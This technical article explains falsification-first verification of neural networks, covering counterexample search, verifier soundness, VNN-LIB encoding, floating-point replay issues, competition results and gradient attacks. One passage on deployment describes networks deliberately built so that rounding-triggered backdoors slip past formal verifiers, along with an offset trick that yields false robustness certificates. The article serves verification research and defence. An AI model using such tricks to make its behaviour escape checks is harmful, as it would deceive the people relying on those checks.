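# Falsification-first workflows: searching for counterexamples before proving or retraining neural networks

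## Why a failure is easier to check than its absence

A falsification-first workflow checks a neural network, or a machine controlled by one, against a stated requirement. Engineers first search for an input that makes the system violate the requirement. If they find none, they then try to prove mathematically that no such input exists. A failure found during this process stops the proof, shows where to refine it, or becomes training data for a repaired network.

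These workflows search for counterexamples first because a failure is easier to check than its absence. One bad input is enough to show that a network fails a requirement, and anyone with a copy of the network can quickly confirm it. Proving that the network meets the requirement means showing that no allowed input violates it, and there are usually infinitely many allowed inputs.

### Properties and counterexamples

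A neural network is a function that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons) to produce other numbers. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. Fitting those examples does not establish how the network behaves on other inputs. A *property*, or specification, is a statement about the network's behavior that must hold for every input in a stated set.

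Researchers have long used ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. It consists of 45 networks, each taking five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder and picking one of five advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. That proof covers a continuous range of positions and speeds.

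A *counterexample* is a single allowed input on which the real network violates the property. An input outside the stated set does not count, nor does one on which only a simplified model of the network violates the property.

Two neurons are enough to show how differently true and false properties behave. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

where x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The largest value of f on this square is 2.

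Suppose somebody claims that f ≤ 1.5 for all allowed inputs. Evaluating f(1, 0) = ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2 refutes the claim, no matter how the input (1, 0) was found. A gradient attack, which changes the input step by step in the direction that raises f, can find such a point quickly, but so can a lucky guess or a buggy program.

Now suppose the claim is f ≤ 3. This one is true, and yet a million evaluations, none of them above 2, would not prove it. To see why, pick a number a between −1 and 1 that is not the x1 of any tested point, and a distance d small enough that no tested x1 lies within d of a. Three more neurons can add a narrow ridge to the function:

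(4/d) · [ReLU(x1 − a + d) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a) + ReLU(x1 − a − d)].

The ridge has height 4 at x1 = a and height zero at every tested point. The enlarged network therefore matches f at all of these points, however many there are, but still violates the claim.

Evaluations can form part of a proof when combined with some fact about the function. Here f is convex (it never curves downward), and a convex function on a square takes its maximum at a corner. The four corner values are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the maximum is 2 and the claim holds. This proof depends on convexity, which most networks lack because negative weights in the later layers usually destroy it.

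### Falsifiers and verifiers

A *falsifier* searches for counterexamples to a property, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. An *attack* is a fast falsifier that usually follows the network's gradient. A *verifier* tries to prove the property for all allowed inputs, and many also return a counterexample when the property is false.

Verifiers usually check whether a property can be violated. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes a query that encodes the violation, and the verifier decides whether any input satisfies it. *SAT* (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, though newcomers may expect the opposite. *UNSAT* (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. For example, if a network's output f exceeds 1.5 for some input but never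 exceeds 3, checking the property f ≤ 1.5 gives SAT and checking f ≤ 3 gives UNSAT.

A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Tools entered in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition on shared problems, differ on both counts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists PyRAT as both sound and complete for ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that is sound but returns "unknown" whenever its calculation is too coarse. It also describes SobolBox, a falsifier that samples the network and then optimises around the most extreme outputs. SobolBox returns UNSAT if the range of outputs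 it has seen excludes a violation, and its developer labels those answers high-confidence but unsound. Like the million evaluations of f, they rest on a finite set of points, although SobolBox chooses its points better.

A sound verifier needs a guarantee about the inputs nobody tried. *Bound propagation* provides one by passing limits through the network layer by layer. In the small example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. These bounds take three lines of arithmetic and hold for every point of the square, but they are too loose to prove f ≤ 3. Splitting the square and bounding each part separately gives bounds tight enough to prove it.

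The calculation is loose because it treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, as if both could reach 2 at once, when x2 pushes them in opposite directions. It effectively replaces f with an *abstraction*, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real network and possibly more. Whatever holds for all behaviours of the abstraction also holds for the network. A violation in the abstraction may be genuine, or it may be a *spurious counterexample*, which violates the property in the simplified model but not in the real system. The value 4 is spurious because no allowed input produces it. A verifier can use such a false alarm to find where its model needs more detail.

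### Checking, finding and ruling out

Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives a fairly precise account of how much harder it is to rule out a failure than to check one. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the evidence's length and the checking time are both bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other question in NP. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

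Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete for properties made of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. The easier half of the proof uses the counterexample itself as short evidence, which can be checked by running it through the network and comparing the output with the property.

The harder half shows that networks can encode 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, works through the formula

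(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4).

The encoding represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not X" as 1 − x. A clause with alternatives p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 0 when all three are false and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU stops a clause with two true alternatives from counting double. The network adds up the clauses, and the sum reaches 3 only if every clause is true, as it is when X2 and X3 are true. Inputs such as 0.4 are neither true nor false, so for each input x the network also computes ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A set of inputs that makes the sum 3 and every extra output zero solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding counterexamples in any network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

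The original proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so a counterexample may not be short. They closed this gap by showing that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one whose written length is polynomial in the size of the problem. They also repaired the encoding of true and false, and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1.

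Checking a counterexample takes little computation, but finding one may be hard because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once we fix which ones are active, the network becomes linear and standard methods settle the question quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. That is the worst case, and the search is often much easier in practice. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, and the first sensible guess is enough to disprove many false properties, such as "f ≤ 1.5". Still, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), which strengthens the hardness results, concludes that reasonable running times require heuristics or networks that training has made easy to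 verify.

The complementary problem, deciding whether every allowed input is fine, is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verifiers answer this question. A counterexample is short evidence for a "no", but no known form of evidence for a "yes" is short for every network. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) observe that a method for producing such evidence would prove that NP = coNP, which might well be false.

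In the same paper, Isac and colleagues modified the verifier Marabou to write out a proof with every UNSAT answer. Each proof is a tree that branches on whether a ReLU is active or inactive, and each leaf shows how to combine the network's equations into a contradiction. Of 180 queries on ACAS Xu, 113 came back UNSAT. Their proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, roughly 13,000 per query, whereas checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. A separate proof checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. A more exact solver then confirmed the UNSAT answer in all 77 cases, so the faults were in the written proofs, probably because of rounding errors. These networks are small, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that proof size could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

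### The order of work

Programmers divided the work the same way long before neural networks became important, testing software before anyone tried to prove it correct. Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Bounded model checking, from the end of the 1990s, checks whether a circuit or program can reach an error within a fixed number of steps, then raises the number. With counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), from about 2000, verifiers attempt the proof on a simplified model and use each spurious counterexample to correct the model. Elboher and colleagues applied CEGAR to neural networks.

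Applied to a network, the workflow runs as follows.

1. State the property: the set of allowed inputs and the condition on the outputs, precisely enough for a program to evaluate both.
2. Search for a counterexample with a falsifier, on a fixed budget of time.
3. Replay any failure on the real network, and confirm that the input belongs to the allowed set.
4. If the failure survives the replay, stop the proof and repair the network (or the property, if that was the mistake), then search again. If the search found nothing, start the verifier, which may still return a counterexample of its own.
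5. Report a counterexample, a proof, or neither, and in the last case say how hard the search was.

The claim f ≤ 1.5 never gets as far as a verifier. The claim f ≤ 3 survives any search and needs the proof.

Several competition tools search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack before bound propagation, and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tries a fixed number of simulated inputs before computing guaranteed bounds. The scoring at VNN-COMP also reflects the asymmetry. The rules reported by Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deduct 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation is counted as correct if and only if it can produce a valid counterexample.

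## Stating the property and replaying a reported failure

A program can check a reported counterexample only if the property states exactly which inputs it allows and which outputs violate it. Most neural network verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, a shared text format, and networks in ONNX, a standard file format for trained models. VNN-COMP requires both formats.

A VNN-LIB file encodes the negation of the property. It lists the conditions that an input and its resulting outputs must together meet to count as a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds.

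### Encoding local robustness

*Local robustness* means that a network's answer stays the same for all small changes to a given input. Take a small classifier with inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and three class scores:

Y0 = 1

Y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. At the input (−0.2, 0.95) the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, so it picks class 0. Suppose this answer must survive any change of up to ε = 0.15 in each input. A counterexample then satisfies

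−0.35 ≤ x1 ≤ −0.05,

0.80 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.00,

Y1 ≥ Y0 or Y2 ≥ Y0.

The range of x2 stops at 1.00 instead of 1.10 because no input can exceed 1. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the syntax of the format's current version. After a line giving the version number, the file reads:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))

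(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.35))
(assert (<= X[0,0] -0.05))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.80))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.00))
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

Indices count from zero, so X[0,0] is x1 and X[0,1] is x2. In this box x1 − x2 is always negative, so Y2 is zero and Y1 equals x1 + x2, which is at most 0.95. No input meets all the conditions, so the property holds.

### Sets that are too wide, conditions that are too weak

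If the author forgets the limit on x2 and writes 1.10, a verifier can return the input (−0.05, 1.10), where Y1 is 1.05 and beats Y0. The input satisfies the file, but the system can never receive it, so retraining the network on it would be wasted work.

The same mistake is harder to spot with real data. A stored image has only 256 brightness levels per colour channel, but a box of allowed inputs also contains every number in between. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, therefore ran a separate search that considered only images with valid brightness levels. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, turns sentences into vectors and allows every vector in the smallest box around a sentence and its rewordings, which can include vectors that no sentence produces. If ε is large enough, the box around an image may also include pictures that a person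 would label differently, so a change in the network's answer would be correct for those pictures.

An input set that is too wide causes false alarms, but a proof over it still covers the inputs that matter. An output condition that is too weak does more harm, because the verifier can prove the weaker property when the intended one is false. If ε is raised to 0.25 in the example, x1 can reach 0.05, and the input (0.05, 1) gives Y1 = 1.05, which is a counterexample. If the author wrote "and" instead of "or", however, a counterexample would need both rival scores to reach Y0 at once. Y2 is zero throughout the box, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable". This result proves only that the two rivals never both reach Y0, and it leaves no failure to inspect. Authors can catch this mistake by evaluating the condition on made-up scores such as (1, 1.05, 0), which should count as a failure.

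Some properties did not fit version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which allowed only one network with one input and one output. Researchers who wanted to compare two networks first merged them into a single file, so the file they verified was no longer the one in use, as Roy and colleagues point out. Version 2.0 accepts several networks, or several copies of one, in the same query, so users can state, for example, that a larger input never produces a smaller output.

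### Replaying the input

A replay should start from the reported input and ignore any output the tool reports. At VNN-COMP 2025, tools had to submit both the input and the output of each counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that some outputs were missing and others differed from what the organisers computed with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. The rules did not clearly cover this case, and the organisers discarded all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

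The 2025 competition already scored 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one, and 0 for "unknown" or a timeout. With these scores, a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 15/16 chance (about 94%) of being correct. When tools disagreed, the counterexample was replayed. If it held up, every tool that had answered UNSAT was counted as wrong; otherwise the UNSAT answers stood. A rounding error in the replay could therefore change which tools earned points.

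### The same counterexample on different hardware

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two small examples. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 because the format has too few digits to store 2^24 + 1, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, but reordering it as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Two machines running the same network file can therefore produce slightly different scores.

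In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property on replay with no numerical tolerance, and then allowing a tolerance of 1e-6.

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 1e-6 | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, 1e-6 |
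|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. The more lenient test produced more wrong answers because accepting more counterexamples means contradicting more UNSAT answers. The published counts support this explanation, since no tool's number of correct SAT answers changed and each tool's correct UNSAT answers fell by exactly as many as its wrong answers rose. NNV lost 19 correct UNSAT answers, and each loss lowered its score by 160 points (10 not earned and 150 deducted) before the organisers rescaled the scores.

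Neither tolerance is right for every case. Zero tolerance can reject a failure that does occur on the machine where the tool found it, while a tolerance of 1e-6 can accept an input that does not violate the property on any machine, and so penalise a correct proof.

### Proofs that do not survive deployment

Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples, since many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Szász and colleagues exploited this by adding neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The neurons compute sums like those above, whose results depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Those results determine whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One such network, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of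 ten. The team tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by order, although none of the team's test environments set off that last one.

An attacker has to build such a network on purpose. Murray tested ordinary ones, using a certifier (a fast verifier for local robustness) that its developers had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. The certifier computes a constant L that limits how fast the winning score's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. It declares an input robust if the lead is greater than L · ε. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, the search over valid images found none.

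Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that swamp the real signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 images robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Murray's remedy is a stricter test that also requires the lead to cover a proven limit on the rounding errors.

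For ordinary networks, rounding matters mostly near a tie, but in a network from an untrusted source it could hide almost any behavior. A verifier that reads only the ONNX file cannot fully rule this out because, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, such files omit too many details of how the network will run. A few researchers verify the network's program code instead. Continental (2026), a car-parts maker that works with the Szász group, reports a new verifier that accounts for changes in the order of operations.

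VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption explicit. A user who declares the inputs and outputs as "float32" is specifying how the network should behave under 32-bit arithmetic. A user who declares them as "real" lets the verifier assume exact arithmetic and accepts that its answer may be unsound for the network as it actually runs.

Users should replay each counterexample on the platform that will run the network, with the same library, number format, hardware and batch size. They should also require it to violate the property by more than rounding error could explain. With ε = 0.2, the example classifier has a single counterexample, (0, 1), where Y0 and Y1 both equal 1, so the slightest rounding error could remove it. With ε = 0.25, the input (0.05, 1) violates the property by 0.05, which is too much for ordinary rounding to erase.

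The user can write the margin into the file. To search for failures by at least 0.001, the user can replace Y1 ≥ Y0 with Y1 ≥ Y0 + 0.001 and change the Y2 condition the same way. For a proof, the conditions should use Y0 − 0.001 instead, so that "unsatisfiable" means every rival stays more than 0.001 below the winner. The margin should exceed the differences between platforms, which the user can measure or, better, bound. If the first search finds nothing and the second finds an input, the network is too close to a tie for either verdict.

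### Replaying simulated failures

A failure found in a simulator is harder to replay, because the input is a signal over time and the result depends on the simulator's settings. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that analyse machines whose state changes over time, has a category for falsifiers. These tools search for inputs that make a simulated system break a requirement, such as throttle and brake signals for a car's automatic transmission. The requirements are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements like "speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds".

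Until 2021 the ARCH-COMP organisers collected only self-reported success rates. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes how they began to collect the signals and rerun them independently. They did this because each team translated the requirements into its own tool's format and ran its own version of the software, so two teams could be solving different problems without noticing. They did not suspect cheating.

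The reruns exposed several kinds of error. A shared file gave the brake's upper limit as 350 instead of 325. The team behind the tool Breach had miscopied a requirement. FalCAuN, which searches a simplified model learned from simulations, reported failures in 49 of 50 trials on one transmission requirement, but the rerun confirmed none of them. The checking program itself had wrong time limits for one requirement, taken from the tool FalStar, and at first it rejected correct results from other teams. Changing MATLAB releases also seemed to shift some results by 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴.

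Small numerical differences were so common that the organisers accepted near misses, within a tolerance set for each requirement. The tolerance was 1.2 for the rule that speed stays below 120, so a run that peaked at 119 could count as a confirmed failure. Ernst and colleagues say near misses often interest engineers because they show that a design has too little margin. Near misses are therefore worth reporting, but under a separate heading from violations.

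By 2026 the rerun was a routine part of the competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists three checks: that the signal stays within its allowed range, that it violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness value (the amount by which the run satisfies or violates the formula) agrees with the verdict. The report gives both the reported and confirmed success rates, which still differ in places. The search method Part-X reported failures in all ten trials on each of two fuel-control requirements, and the checker confirmed none. The checker does not yet support the competition's F-16 aircraft model or its synthetic models.

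In 2026, a checker rejected signals from two tools only because the results file had rounded them. The fuel-control requirement allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and the signals came extremely close to that limit without reaching it. The file format limits the number of digits to keep files small, so the values were saved as exactly 61.2, which is out of range. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any 32-bit floating-point number exactly, and seventeen are enough for a 64-bit one, so a counterexample should be saved with at least that many.

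## Attacking a network before trying to prove it safe

Attacking first makes sense because a verifier can run for minutes on a property that a single input would refute. The attack needs a number to minimise, a way to step towards smaller values, and enough starting points that one unlucky start does not determine the result.

### Turning the property into a margin

Attacks guide their search with a *margin*, a number that shrinks as an input gets closer to violating the property and is negative when the input violates it. A yes-or-no check cannot guide the search, because it returns the same result for an input that nearly violates the property and one that is far from violating it.

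The two-neuron network from the first section computes f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. For the false claim f ≤ 1.5, the margin is m = 1.5 − f. At (0.5, 0) the network outputs 1, so the margin is 0.5. At (1, 0) it outputs 2, so the margin is −0.5, which refutes the claim. For a classifier, the usual margin is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score.

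### Projected gradient descent

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) starts at some allowed input x and repeats one update:

x ← P(x − α · ∇m(x)).

The gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each input, and α is the step size. The projection P moves any coordinate that has left its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. The attack stops when the margin turns negative or it reaches the step limit.

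At (0.5, 0) both ReLUs are active, so m = 1.5 − 2·x1 and its gradient is (−2, 0). One step with α = 0.25 adds 0.5 to x1 and reaches (1, 0), where the claim fails. Many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input moves by the same amount regardless of the slope's size. That version takes two steps here, first to (0.75, 0), where f is exactly 1.5, and then to (1, 0).

Whether PGD finds a violation depends on where it starts. If x1 is below −|x2|, both ReLUs receive negative numbers and output zero. Small changes to the input leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. These starting points form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which covers a quarter of the square. From almost anywhere else, PGD reaches a violation within eight steps of this size.

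The remedy is to restart from random points. If each start is drawn uniformly from the square, all k starts fail with probability (1/4)^k, which is 1 in 64 for three starts and about 1 in a million for ten.

Real networks are rarely this easy to attack, and nobody knows the success rate of a single start in advance. If it is s, then k independent starts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k. With s = 1 in 100,000, even 10,000 restarts miss the failure about 90% of the time. Taking more steps would not help a start that is on a flat region or has settled in a local minimum, where every small move increases the margin.

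### One target per wrong class

The usual classifier margin has a weakness of its own. It follows whichever rival is closest at the moment, and that rival may never be able to win. Suppose a classifier has one input x between 0 and 1, and its scores are

Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0.95 − 0.1x, Y2 = 2x − 0.6.

At x = 0.5, the rival classes score Y1 = 0.90 and Y2 = 0.40, so the attack tries to raise Y1. It moves left and gets stuck at x = 0, where Y1 = 0.95. If it had moved right, class 2 would have won easily, because Y2 reaches 1.4 there.

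A targeted attack avoids this by running once for each wrong class j and minimising only Y0 − Yj. This takes nine runs per image with ten classes and 99 with a hundred. Graphics processors reduce the extra time because they can run thousands of starting points and targets through the network together. An attacker with little time can try only the few highest-scoring wrong classes.

### Attacking properties that are not about robustness

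Off-the-shelf attacks mostly test local robustness, but many properties do not have that form. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer showed how to convert such properties into local robustness properties.

The conversion begins with the negated property, written as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of inequalities that must all hold, and each becomes a separate attack problem. Extra layers at the end of the network compute how far each inequality is from holding and add up the shortfalls. The sum is zero when all the inequalities hold, which means the input violates the property, and positive otherwise. Adding a second output fixed at zero turns the network into a two-output classifier. Finding a violation is then an ordinary robustness problem, where the attack searches for an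 input that stops the classifier from ranking the sum above the zero.

Take the three-score classifier from the previous section, where Y0 = 1, Y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and Y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose the property says that Y1 and Y2 never both reach Y0, for any input in the square. The sum of shortfalls is

g = ReLU(Y0 − Y1) + ReLU(Y0 − Y2).

At (0.6, 0) the rivals' scores are 1.2 and 0.6, so g = 0.4, all of it from Y2. The gradient of g is (−1, 1), and one step against it of size 0.25 leads to (0.85, −0.25). There the rivals' scores are 1.7 and 1.1, g is zero, and the property fails.

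The same team built the method into a tool called DNNF. According to their entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), DNNF handles properties that relate outputs to inputs, such as y > x, and never proves that a property holds. In the competition, it used its own version of PGD. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a framework that builds a network from data about a system and passes it to DNNF, so that PGD and several other attacks can be used on it. A counterexample found on the learned network is only a candidate until the real system fails on the same input.

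Benchmark designers sometimes do a similar conversion by hand. The VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN checks an aircraft-taxiing controller against limits that depend on the controller's input. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, because the file format could not otherwise express the property.

Shriver entered a new tool, Agate, in the 2026 competition. The tool combines all the alternatives into a single network and runs an attack and a simple proof method in parallel. A late bug in the code that post-processed its counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers credited Agate with no counterexamples, counted 955 of its answers as wrong and gave it a score of zero. Running each counterexample through the original network before reporting it would have exposed the bug.

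### What happens to the survivors

If the attack finds nothing, the verifier computes guaranteed bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, computes them. The tool constructs a linear function that never exceeds the margin over the box of allowed inputs. This function's minimum is easy to compute because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If the minimum is positive, the margin is positive throughout the box and the property holds.

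The true claim f ≤ 3 shows why linear bounds are worth the trouble. Each ReLU in f receives a number z between −2 and 2, and over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

which proves the claim in one pass. The cruder bounds in the first section stopped at 4. The linear bounds do better because they keep track of x2, and it cancels.

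For the claim f ≤ 2.5, one pass is not enough. The claim is true, since f never exceeds 2, but the bound of 3 cannot confirm it. The complete search then splits the square. For x1 between −1 and 0, the same calculation with narrower ranges gives f ≤ 1.34. For x1 between 0 and 1 it gives 2.67, which is still too high, so the search splits that half again at 0.5. The two new pieces have bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, and the proof is finished. (Verifiers can also look for failures inside this search.)

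The attack therefore refutes any claim of the form f ≤ c with c below 2, and a single pass of linear bounds proves any with c of 3 or more. The slow search is needed only when 2 ≤ c < 3.

Bounds without an attack can leave a user with little information. MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* includes an example that tests a digit classifier on 500 images, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. Bounds alone verify 38 images and leave 462 "unproven". Some of those 462 may have counterexamples and others may be robust, but the output does not distinguish them. Another example uses a different network, allows changes of up to 0.01, and combines bounds with a PGD attack of 100 restarts, without the complete search. Of 20 images, the function finds counterexamples for 13, verifies 4 and leaves 3 unproven.

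### When attacking first saves time

An attack takes time on every instance (one network with one property) but saves time only when it succeeds. Let A be the time the attack takes per instance, p the share of instances whose property is false, and q the share of those that the attack refutes. Let V be the average time the proof tool would need on the instances the attack refutes, and U its average time on the rest.

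Without an attack, the average time per instance is

p·q·V + (1 − p·q)·U.

With an attack first, it is

A + (1 − p·q)·U.

The difference is p·q·V − A, so attacking first saves time when A < p·q·V. The proof tool's time on instances the attack cannot refute does not affect the difference, because the tool has to work on them either way.

Suppose an attack takes 2 seconds and finds 90% of failures, and the proof tool takes 60 seconds on a false property. If 40% of the properties are false, running the attack first avoids an average of 0.4 × 0.9 × 60 = 21.6 seconds of proof time per property, for a net saving of 19.6 seconds. If only 2% are false, it avoids 1.08 seconds, for a net loss of about 0.9 seconds. The attack breaks even when 2/54, or about 3.7%, of the properties are false.

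The share p depends heavily on the network. In MathWorks' 20-image example above, at least 13 properties are false, or 65%. For a second digit network, labeled robust in the documentation, 493 of 500 images were verified under the same size of change, 2 were violated and 5 were unproven. That puts p at 1.4% at most, and the 2-second attack would take more time than it saved.

The rule slightly underestimates the value of attacks. It assumes that every attack takes the full time A, although an attack can stop at the first counterexample it finds. It also considers only time. If the proof tool would have timed out on a false property, a successful attack gives a definite answer instead of "unknown", which may matter more than the seconds saved. And a loss of 0.9 seconds is minor if missing a failure would have serious consequences.

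A similar comparison determines whether to attack before or after a quick bounding pass. Suppose the pass takes B seconds per instance and proves a share r of the instances. The attack should go first if it settles more instances per second, which means p·q/A is larger than r/B. With the first set of numbers, the attack takes 2 seconds per instance and settles 36% of them. A bounding pass that takes half a second and proves 30% should therefore go first. The two stages then take 1.9 seconds per instance on average, compared with 2.3 if the attack goes first.

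### Attack settings in real verifiers

α,β-CROWN leaves this choice to the user. Its setting `pgd_order` runs the attack before the quick bounding pass, after it, or not at all, and another setting fixes the number of restarts. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the developers' own settings for the ACAS Xu networks, which are "after" and 10,000 restarts. The same settings switch the quick pass off, so the attack still comes ahead of the complete search. Ten thousand restarts sounds extravagant, but these networks are small enough for a graphics processor to run the starts in large batches.

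NNV first searches for violations by sampling inputs, without using gradients. If it finds none, it computes a coarse approximation of the network's possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set where that is feasible. Its successor n2v, written in Python by the same group, includes a PGD attack, which uses gradients.

Run times from the 2026 competition show how quickly tools can find counterexamples. Of the first 55 ACAS Xu instances, six were false. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for each in under half a second and took around two seconds for a typical proof. NNV needed seven or eight seconds for the false instances and at least 19 for the proofs it completed. These times don't measure V, because both tools search for failures first and their times on false properties already reflect that benefit. To measure V, a user has to switch the attack off on a sample of instances.

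### What attacks find in competition

VNN-COMP results give a rough idea of p. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, α,β-CROWN returned 1,082 correct SAT answers (counterexamples) and 1,493 correct UNSAT answers (proofs) on the competition's main set of benchmarks. In 2026 it returned 1,182 and 1,982. False properties thus made up 42% of the instances it solved in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, supplied more than half of these counterexamples, with 647 of the 1,082 in 2025 and 662 of the 1,182 in 2026. Without it, the shares of false properties fall to 29% and 25%. The shares also range widely across benchmarks, from none on a set of database and video-streaming networks to all 50 instances on a test of whether ACAS Xu outputs rise with their inputs.

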